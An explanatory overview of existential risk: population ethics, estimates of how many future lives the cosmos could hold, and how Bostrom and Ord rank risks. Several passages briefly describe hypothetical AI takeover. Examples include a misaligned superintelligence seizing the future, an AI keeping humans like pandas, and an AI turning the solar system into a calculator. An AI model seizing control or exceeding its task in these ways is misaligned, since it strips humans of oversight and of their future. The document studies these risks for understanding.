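# Astronomical future value and the range of AI futures from catastrophe to utopia

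## What existential risk and astronomical future value mean

Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early, or permanently loses its chance of a good future. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the term its standard definition. Philosophers, economists and scientists who study particular dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, have since built a small academic field around the idea.

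Much of the writing in this field depends on how many people could live in the future. If civilisation survives for a very long time, and especially if it spreads beyond Earth, future people may vastly outnumber everyone alive now. Many writers infer that the future could contain far more value than the present, a claim known as astronomical value. Whether the inference holds depends on how one weighs uncertain outcomes and on whether it matters that people who could have lived never do.

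### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome, if it happens, is an existential catastrophe. When he restated the definition in 2013, he specified that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for *desirable* development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy. The word "premature" matters because extinction at that point would not destroy anything that anyone could have saved.

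Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe (*Beyond Existential Risk*, 2026), though most people who encounter the phrase "existential risk" take it to mean extinction.

An existential catastrophe doesn't require extinction. In an example from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades, and everyone dies. Most of the damage came when the regime took over, though humanity survived for thousands of years afterward. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes another case, in which an AI seizes power, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive much as humans conserve giant pandas.

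Human extinction is also not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines *Homo sapiens* evolving into a different species, or giving way to some other kind of being, perhaps one that humans made. If these successors are intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences), and their lives go well, then the extinction of humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. This conclusion depends heavily on the successors being sentient, and people disagree sharply about whether AI successors could be, and whether sentience would be enough if they were.

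### Expected value

Nobody knows which future will come about, so writers on existential risk compare actions by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a rescue plan that is certain to save 100 people has an expected value of 100 lives saved, while a plan with a one-in-five chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saving no one has an expected value of 200.

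- Safe plan: 1 × 100 = 100 lives
- Risky plan: 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200 lives

The risky plan has twice the expected value, even though it fails four times out of five. Plenty of people would still choose the safe plan, and that preference gets stronger as the risky plan's chance of success shrinks and its prize grows.

The same calculation can be applied to the whole future. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the opening essay of a series on the long-run future, assigns the best feasible future a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of roughly 0. It supposes, for illustration, that civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, it will achieve a tenth of that best feasible value. The expected value of the future is therefore 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 0.10.

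Expected value also helps with a flaw in the standard definition of existential risk. Suppose the totalitarian regime has a weak point that gives people a 1% chance of one day overthrowing it. If humanity's "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover hasn't destroyed it. Greaves thinks this is plainly the wrong answer, since the concept exists to pick out events like the takeover. Calling the loss permanent doesn't help, because people might still overthrow the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Say a free future is worth 100 and the regime's future is worth nothing. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1, so it is a catastrophe even if people later overthrow the regime. If the regime then removes its weak point, expected value drops from 1 to 0, which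 is a second catastrophe under their definition.

An escape, by contrast, would multiply expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They call the chance of one "existential hope", and suggest the origin of life was probably an example of a eucatastrophe.

This repair leaves open what "a large fraction" is a fraction of. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She counts any event nearly that bad, or worse, as existential. This measure works only if painless extinction would be enormously bad, which she assumes for the sake of the definition while noting that philosophers dispute it.

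### Whether an unborn life is a loss

The central question in the dispute is whether the world loses anything when a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, if the decision leaves nobody else better or worse off.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit asks the general question of whether it would be in itself better if more people existed with lives worth living. He writes that some people find it plausible to answer no, others believe the answer is yes, and others are undecided.

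Someone who holds the total view answers yes. On this view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, which is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing. Wellbeing is measured on a scale where zero is the point at which a life becomes worth living. The online article *Population Ethics* gives the example of a world with 100 people at level 10 and a world with 200 people at level 5. Both contain 1,000 units, so they are equally good. Extra wellbeing counts the same whether it goes to people who already exist or to new people.

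The total view implies that for any world, however good, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. For example, 200,000 people at level 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living, have 2,000 units in total, while those 100 people at level 10 have only 1,000. Some defenders of the total view accept the conclusion and argue that people are bad at intuitively adding up very many small goods.

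Someone who holds a person-affecting view says that the unborn child is no loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the attitude as "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The usual argument is that an outcome can be better only if it is better *for someone*, and existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because someone who never exists has no wellbeing to compare. So creating a happy person does not improve the world, except through its effects on other people, such as the parents.

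But the same two steps seem to show that creating a person whose life is unbroken agony does not make the world worse, which almost nobody believes. A defender has to explain why misery counts against creating a life when happiness does not count in favour of it.

In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys these theories and several compromises between total and average wellbeing, and finds a serious objection to each. She also describes proofs that no theory can satisfy every condition in certain sets, though each condition looks compelling. She concludes that the choice appears to be one of "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". That makes it hard to dismiss either answer about the unborn child as a simple mistake.

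Extinction raises the same question as the couple's decision. If everyone alive died tomorrow, about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, which is terrible on either view. On the total view, that is only a small part of the loss, because every happy life that would have followed is lost too. On a simple person-affecting view, those later lives add nothing to the loss. So a large number of possible future people does not by itself make extinction astronomically bad. Their absence must also count, or there must be some other reason to care whether humanity continues. Greaves points out that such reasons exist, so one can think extinction astronomically bad without accepting the total view. She adds that people who give strong priority to preventing suffering may not regard early extinction as bad, and that some people believe humans do so much harm to other species that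 extinction would be a net gain.

### Longtermism, lock-in and the part played by AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) contrast it with ordinary calls for long-term thinking about poverty or climate, which look decades or perhaps a century ahead. Longtermists take seriously the idea that what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. In the post *'Longtermism'*, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes this view from strong longtermism, which holds that influencing the long-term future is *the* key priority rather than *a* key priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their long-run impact.

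A person can be a longtermist without accepting the total view or thinking that existential risk comes before everything else. Longtermism as Forethought's essay describes it also involves no duty to maximise good outcomes by whatever means. A longtermist does need some reason to think that present actions can have lasting effects, and the possibility of lock-in is one such reason. Lock-in occurs when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely to leave. Extinction is obviously irreversible, but a set of values, a constitution or a division of territory might be almost as permanent.

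History gives little reason to expect permanent arrangements of that sort, because rulers die and their successors change their minds. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that advanced AI could remove these limits. People could have an AI system enforce a constitution, and the system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its goals had not drifted. Space settlement might have a similar effect. If the distances between stars made a star system much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrived first could hold it indefinitely. A short-lived advantage might also grow into a permanent one. For example, a dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to find a way of keeping it for another twenty, and within those twenty get the AI that makes the regime permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century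 as at least as likely as extinction, though this is a judgement about technology that does not yet exist.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and a misaligned superintelligence might be able to take control of the future from humans entirely. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences that matter morally. If such minds are possible, they could outnumber biological people, and how society treats them would then do much to determine whether the future is good or bad.

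### The line from worst to best

Forethought places possible futures on a single scale of value, from catastrophe at 0 to a near-best future at 1. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future below 0, which it calls an "infernotopia", and also describes common-sense utopia in full.

| Future | Place on the line | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Universe of suffering | Below zero, perhaps very far below | Huge numbers of beings living long lives of excruciating pain |
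| Extinction | About zero | No further lives, good or bad, descended from life on Earth |
| Continuation of today | Usually above zero | The main features of the present world, extended over a very long time |
| Common-sense utopia | Above today | A hundred billion people at any time, wonderfully happy and free, with war gone, nature restored and very little suffering among animals or digital minds |
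| Near-best future | Close to 1 | Most of the value that is physically achievable, in a form nobody can yet describe with confidence |

The zero point is partly a convention. If we define the value of humanity's future as whatever immediate, painless extinction would take away, then extinction has a value of zero. Other catastrophes can leave people alive in a future whose value is still close to zero, as in the example of humans kept like pandas.

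Where today's world falls on Forethought's line depends on whose lives are counted, and Forethought counts only human ones. A reader who also counted farmed and wild animals, and thought their suffering outweighed human happiness, would have to place the present below zero. That reader would then have a reason to see a long continuation of today's world as worse than extinction.

People who agree on the order of the points may still disagree about the distances between them. Forethought puts today and common-sense utopia close together near the bottom of the line, with nearly all of it above them. Intuitively, though, a world of a hundred billion happy people already seems to have most of what anyone could want. People also disagree about how far the line runs below zero, and so about how much weight to give s-risks, the risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history.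 Much of the argument over priorities comes from disagreement about these distances. If every surviving civilisation ends up near the top, avoiding catastrophe is almost all that matters for the long run, which is roughly the reasoning behind Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok. But if survivors could end up anywhere on the line, a good deal also depends on what they do next.

Two questions follow. The first is how writers describe a catastrophe or a near-best future, and how much detail they can honestly give. The second is how the amount of value in a near-best future changes the way people rank risks, and in particular whether someone who set that value aside would rank AI first.

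## Physical estimates of how many lives the future could hold

To estimate how many people could live in the future, writers multiply the number of places where people could live by the number each place could support and by how long it could support them. Physics puts fairly firm limits on the places and the time. The number of people per place is mostly a guess about technology, especially if some of them are minds running on computers. Bostrom has published two totals for the same region of space that differ by a factor of 10²³, mostly because one counts biological people and the other counts digital ones.

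### People who stay on Earth

In his 1983 essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many people would never be born if a nuclear war caused human extinction. He assumed that the world population would otherwise stay at nearly five billion, its level at the time, that people would live about a century, and that humanity would last ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 such lifetimes, so extinction would prevent about 500 trillion births.

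Bostrom (2013) assumed fewer people and a much longer run. The Earth could stay habitable for about another billion years. If a billion people were alive at any time, each living for a century, the total would be:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, instead based estimates on how long species last. The age of our own species suggests that natural disasters won't wipe us out for at least another 87,000 years. Mammal species typically last one to ten million years, and mass extinctions happen every 30 to 100 million years. At about 11 billion lives per century, these timespans imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ future lives. Newberry's preferred lifespan of a million years gives about 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion.

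Those records leave out war, engineered disease and other risks humans create. Newberry still thinks the totals are conservative, because early extinction could shorten our future by at most a million years, while good protection could add hundreds of millions. This argument holds only if humanity has a fair chance of reducing the yearly risk of extinction to almost zero.

### The Virgo Supercluster

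People who left Earth would have far more energy to live on. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives go unlived while the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, burn with nobody using their energy. He started from three rough figures:

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second.
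- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

So the supercluster could run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

The computing figure assumes 10²⁵ minds per star. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which would provide nearly 40 watts for each mind, while a human brain uses about 20. Reaching the figure would therefore require computers only about half as efficient as brains, but also a way to collect nearly all of a star's light.

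Bostrom repeated the calculation for readers who doubt that computers could house minds. If an average star supported 10¹⁰ biological people, slightly more than Earth has now, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a much larger estimate of the loss, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century. He based it on how fast usable energy in the supercluster turns into waste heat, and assumed that a civilisation could have used all of that energy. No known technology comes close to that, and Bostrom rejected the assumption as far too generous for a figure meant to be a minimum.

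### How far anyone could go

The Virgo Supercluster is a tiny part of the region a civilisation might reach. That region is limited because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even a light signal sent today would never reach the most distant galaxies.

Cosmologists measure these distances on a grid that stretches with space, so that galaxies keep roughly fixed positions on it. Let *a*(*t*) be the scale of the grid at time *t*, with today's scale set to 1. In a short time d*t*, light crosses *c* d*t* of actual space, which is *c* d*t* ÷ *a*(*t*) on the grid. Adding up these steps gives the distance to the farthest galaxy that light could ever reach:

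*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* ÷ *a*(*t*), from today to the infinite future

The sum is finite because the scale will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Light will then get half as far across the grid in each such period as in the one before, so the distances add up like 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + .... *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the total at 16.5 billion light years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6.

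Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that radius and together contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The round figure of 10²² reachable star systems is the middle of that range. These galaxies are less than 5% of the ones we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of very distant galaxies, are already out of reach.

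Each year, about three galaxies move permanently out of reach, and the reachable volume of the universe shrinks by about one part in five billion. A civilisation that waited a million years before setting out would lose access to 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached. It would lose 2% if it waited 100 million years and 20% if it waited a billion. After about 150 billion years, it could reach only the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together.

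The amount of matter a civilisation could reach depends much more on its speed than on when it starts. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as it could at light speed.

All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density as space expands. Ord notes that this isn't settled. If dark energy thinned out fast enough, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. If it grew denser, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

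### Whether probes could get there

No spacecraft has reached another star, so the case that interstellar travel is feasible depends on designs. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what known physics allows and what future engineers might plausibly build. They assumed that humans will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task people can perform.

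"Eternity in Six Hours" suggests that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself, since a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. Similar machines would first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector would power more mining, and at that exponential pace the machines would finish taking the planet apart in about 31 years. The swarm would then power launchers that fired probes directly at every reachable galaxy, and each probe that arrived would repeat the process for the stars around it.

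Stopping is the hard part, because a probe has to carry the fuel to slow itself down. Armstrong and Sandberg think probes that use nuclear fission to slow down could travel at 50% of the speed of light and reach 116 million galaxies. Fusion would allow 80% and 762 million galaxies, and antimatter 99% and about four billion. The fusion launch would need the most energy, about six hours of the solar output collected by the swarm. If the machines weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, that launch would need 11,400 years of the same output, which is still very little on a cosmic scale.

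Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so they would send 40 to each galaxy to get one through. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, their formula gives more than 10¹⁴ probes per galaxy, and they accept that leaving the Local Group would become difficult.

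### Totals for everything within reach

Bostrom extended his estimate to the whole reachable region in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted on the forum LessWrong as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. He assumed that one star in ten has a habitable planet and that each of these planets holds a billion people for a billion years. That gives 10¹⁶ lives per planet, the same as his Earth-only estimate, and 10³⁵ lives across about 10²⁰ stars.

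He calculated that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital lives, each a century long. He estimated that computers around those stars could perform 10⁸⁵ operations before the stars burn out, and that simulating one brain for a century takes about 10²⁷ operations.

Newberry estimates a total of 10⁵⁴ digital people across the reachable universe. This is lower than Bostrom's estimate mainly because Newberry gives each mind 20 watts and uses only 1% of the starlight, while Bostrom's figures imply a few thousandths of a watt per mind.

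| Estimate | Source | Lives | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, from species records | Newberry | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ in total | Humans last about as long as past extinctions suggest |
| Earth, after a nuclear war averted | Sagan, 1983 | 5 × 10¹⁴ in total | A steady population for ten million years |
| Earth, while habitable | Bostrom, 2013 | 10¹⁶ in total | A billion people for a billion years |
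| Solar System, biological | Newberry | 10²⁷ in total | People use all the Sun's light as productively as the Earth uses its share |
| Virgo Supercluster, biological | Bostrom, 2003 | 10²³ per century | Ten billion people around an average star |
| Virgo Supercluster, digital | Bostrom, 2003 | 10³⁸ per century | Computers use nearly all starlight and can run minds |
| Virgo Supercluster, from entropy | Ćirković, 2002 | 10⁴⁶ per century | No usable energy goes to waste |
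| Reachable universe, biological | Bostrom, 2014 | 10³⁵ in total | One star in ten has a habitable planet |
| Reachable universe, digital | Newberry | 10⁵⁴ in total | Each mind needs 20 watts |
| Reachable universe, digital | Bostrom, 2014 | 10⁵⁸ in total | Computers get close to the physical limit of efficiency |

The future could hold even more than 10⁵⁸ lives, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that by waiting 500 billion years, a civilisation could do a trillion times as much computing with the same energy. But he doubts that hardware could work reliably in such cold, and physicists have questioned the strategy of waiting.

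Some of Newberry's other figures don't follow from his inputs. He estimates that the Milky Way could hold 10²⁵ biological people, but multiplying his Solar System figure by the number of stars gives about 2 × 10³⁰. He also puts the expected number of lives at 10²⁸ under an extremely sceptical reader's assumptions, but those assumptions give about 10²³. His headline estimate, an expected 10³⁰ lives across all scenarios, looks far too low given his own figures. If digital people could number 10⁵⁴, even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of that outcome would contribute 10³⁶ expected lives.

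### What the numbers leave open

None of these calculations shows that anyone will settle space. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that it would take only one willing group, such as a religious movement, a band of exiles or a government that wants to get there before its rivals. But people might also decide against it or delay it. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming or settling space, and on Ord's figures even a very long ban would only slightly reduce how much is reachable. In *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, the writer Holden Karnofsky says the view that galaxy-scale expansion will never happen is also "wild". He adds that expansion wouldn't necessarily be good.

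If settlement is easy, we also need to explain why nobody has settled our galaxy already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than two million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago, but we see no sign of any. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, in which case there may be plenty of room to expand, or something may stop civilisations from expanding and may stop ours too.

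Space that looks empty to us may already be occupied. Ord notes that a civilisation expanding towards us at half the speed of light would have covered half the distance by the time we could first see it. Bostrom's 2014 totals assume there are no other civilisations, and he limited his 2003 estimate to the Virgo Supercluster partly because a larger region is more likely to contain them. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilisation would mean some limit on our own growth.

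The digital estimates also assume that brain simulations would feel something, which physics can't settle. Counting operations per second shows only how many simulations a computer could run. Newberry acknowledges that building human-level AI would not by itself create digital *people*. A commenter on the LessWrong reprint doubts that human lives are the right unit, since future minds might live in swarms with no clear individuals to count.

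Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilisation that could provide them might not do so, and a future with 10⁵⁸ miserable lives would be worse than an empty one.

The doomsday argument also casts doubt on the large totals. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If another 10¹⁶ are on the way, we are among the first hundred-thousandth of all humans, which seems like a surprising coincidence. Newberry replies that philosophers haven't agreed on this kind of reasoning. Under one rival principle, a world with more people gives each of us more chances to exist, and this exactly cancels the doomsday effect. He adds that even if the argument works, it only sets a starting estimate that other evidence can change.

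Defenders of astronomical value can accept many of these doubts and still argue from the number of people who could live on Earth. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Number of future people* concedes that the estimates are very uncertain, but argues that future people could still vastly outnumber everyone alive now. Even 10¹³ lives is more than a thousand times the present population, and 10¹⁶ is more than a million times. This argument requires humanity to last for tens of thousands of years or more, in lives worth living, but it doesn't require starships, digital minds or unoccupied galaxies.

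But anyone who relies on the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives for Earth alone has to keep using that number. An action with a one-in-10²⁴ chance of securing 10⁵⁸ lives has an expected value of 10³⁴ lives, but if only 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, its expected value is a hundred-millionth of one life.

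## The ethical argument that turns the size of the future into a ranking of risks

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, a prediction that researchers have since tested on the public. Parfit himself thought the difference between losing 99% of people and losing everyone was very much greater.

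With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99% of them would leave 80 million survivors. Killing the survivors too would add only about 1% to the death toll. But they could have descendants, and Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation could last for even a small part of that time, nearly all of its history is still to come, and the deaths of the last 80 million people would prevent that history from happening.

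Parfit thought people could agree with him for different reasons. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. Someone who cares little about totals might instead regret the end of science, art and progress towards a just world. Only the utilitarian's reason gets stronger in proportion to the number of future lives, and most of the later argument about ranking risks relies on it.

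### Safety before speed

Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* uses this kind of comparison to argue that utilitarians should care far more about whether space is settled than about when. He holds this view although, even on his lower estimate, each second of delay loses over ten trillion potential lives. At that rate, someone who brought settlement forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

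Suppose that a settled future has a total value of V and produces it evenly over T years.

- Delaying settlement by d years loses V × d ÷ T.
- Lowering existential risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × V in expectation.
- These amounts are equal when d = 0.01 × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, the break-even delay d is 10 million years, and a longer T makes it longer. This is why Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The simple calculation slightly overstates the value of speed, because a delay loses nothing if civilisation dies out before it settles anywhere. If the chance of survival were one half, the break-even delay would be 20 million years. Ord's figures for cosmic expansion give a similar answer, since a delay of about 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable universe.

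People could realistically cause delays of years or decades. Waiting a century would lose a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

Bostrom thinks many non-utilitarians should agree. They can value friendship, noble character or beauty instead of happiness, as long as the value adds up across people and doesn't shrink with time. He says both conditions can be relaxed somewhat, but the one about time can't be relaxed far. If we discounted future value by 1% a year, each year of delay would reduce the total by about 1%, and making us one percentage point safer would be worth roughly one year of delay instead of 10 million.

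### Maxipok and the kinds of catastrophe

Bostrom first stated the Maxipok rule in 2002. It tells us to make an "okay outcome" as likely as possible, and any future without an existential disaster counts as okay. People often credit the rule to his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which restated it and defended it more fully.

Maxipok follows from maximising expected value if we assume that every okay outcome has about the same enormous value V and every catastrophe has a value of about zero. The expected value of the future is then V multiplied by the probability of an okay outcome, and since V is fixed, the only way to increase the expected value is to make an okay outcome more likely. MacAskill and Assadi reject that assumption in *Beyond Existential Risk* because surviving civilisations could differ greatly in value.

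Bostrom contrasts Maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never rule out extinction, so the worst case for any action is that everyone is about to die. Following maximin would therefore mean doing whatever is best on that assumption, such as partying. He presents Maxipok as a rule of thumb that leaves room for other moral aims.

To apply it, we need to know what counts as a catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In 2013 he replaced them with categories based on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the highest achievable productivity and control over nature. The old and new categories match only roughly.

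| Name in 2002 | What happens | An example Bostrom gave | Nearest category in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | An AI with orders to solve a maths problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Humans live on but never develop much greater capacities than ours | Civilisation collapses and lacks the easily mined fuel and metal it needs to rebuild | Permanent stagnation |
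| Shriek | An advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | A small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values | Flawed realisation |
| Whimper | An advanced civilisation arises and then slowly loses what we value | Competition drives out beings that spend any resources on play or other pleasures | Subsequent ruination |

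Under this scheme, staying at roughly today's level of technology forever is also a catastrophe. Bostrom concludes that giving up technology would not save us from existential risk, because it would bring about a crunch. This outcome is a disaster only by comparison with a far larger and better future that people could have had, so a reader who would be content with a long, peaceful continuation of the present has no reason to call it one.

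### How permanence reorders risks

Bostrom also classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He calls a risk "endurable" if they can and "terminal" if they can't. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be horrible but endurable for humanity as a whole. He puts a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan in the same class, though it could be terminal for the cities hit. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

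This can reverse the order in which we would otherwise rank two risks. Suppose disaster A has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and would kill 99% of eight billion people. Disaster B has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would kill everyone. Their expected death tolls are:

- A: 0.1 × 7.92 billion = 792 million deaths
- B: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million deaths

Counting only present deaths, A is about 100 times worse. The comparison is different if we also count the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom estimated for people who never leave the Earth. B would prevent all of them, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 10¹⁶, or 10¹³ lives. A would prevent them only if its survivors never recovered. If the chance of that is r, A's expected loss is 0.1 × r × 10¹⁶, or r × 10¹⁵ lives. Present deaths are too few to matter at this scale. The two losses are equal when r is 0.01, so B is worse if A's survivors have less than a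 1% chance of never recovering.

The 1% is the probability of B divided by the probability of A, so replacing 10¹⁶ with 10⁵⁸ would not change it. But the future has to be fairly large for B to be worse. If A's survivors were certain to recover, B would be worse only if more than about 800 billion future lives were at stake. At 11 billion lives per century, that many lives would take roughly 7,000 years.

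So the ranking depends much more on the chance of recovery than on the size of the cosmos, and there is little evidence about that chance. Eighty million people is a lot, but Bostrom was not certain that a collapsed civilisation would recover, since we may have used up resources it would need. Surviving records of our technology would help. If the chance of never recovering were 5%, A would be five times worse than B even with the whole future counted.

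A disaster can also do permanent damage by making other disasters more likely. Ord estimates that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century, even though few such wars would kill everyone directly. That is more than he attributes to all natural risks combined.

### Ord's ranking

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains the best-known ranking of existential risks. It estimates the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, and puts the total at 1 in 6. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed four of the main dangers. He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI, and gave no new numbers.

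| Danger | Ord's estimate in 2020 | His view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed, with no clear direction |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed, for pandemics in general |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Higher |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Lower |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Outside the talk |

The evidence behind these numbers varies a great deal. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord bases his estimate for natural dangers on how long humans have already survived. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion. The true risk must be much lower, and Ord puts it at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers together.

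No such record exists for dangers that people create. Ord rates engineered pandemics much higher than natural ones because evolution favours germs that spread, not germs that kill every host, while a weapons programme or a murderous cult could aim directly at mass death. For AI, he judges that there is a 50% chance that someone builds AI more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that we then lose control of our future, and he multiplies the two.

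- 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, by a researcher at Convergence Analysis, questions whether even that margin is wide enough. If the AI estimate is three times too high, AI ties with engineered pandemics, so the order of those two risks is uncertain even within Ord's own margin. AI's lead over nuclear war and climate change is much more secure, because Ord would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to erase it.

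The post also points out that "unaligned AI" is ambiguous. Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control for its own ends, but he also mentions misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines, and it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them. If it doesn't, his total for AI should be higher.

*Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the exact numbers matter, even if all these dangers deserve more attention. On its account, Ord's central claim that we live in a short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk fails if his largest estimates are much too high. His estimates for AI and engineered pandemics make up most of his total.

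His 2024 revisions show what kinds of evidence can change the estimates. He now considers climate risk lower because emissions are well below the worst pathway and scientists have narrowed the likely range of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, so extreme warming looks less likely. He considers nuclear risk higher because Russia invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a donor that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk was pulling out. For pandemics, faster vaccine development was good news, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next one.

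On AI, Ord welcomed the attention from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He also thought language models might be safer than the game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book, because they aren't inherently agents that pursue goals. By November 2025 he thought that advantage was fading. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said developers had brought back reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success, and models were acting like agents again. He called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now", though he added that bright people in the field still think it is overblown.

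### Why AI comes first

The ethical argument alone doesn't put AI at the top of the ranking. In 2002, Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly die out in rough order of probability, and he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. His reasons for caring about extinction were much the same as Ord's in 2020. They differed mainly in how likely they thought each danger was.

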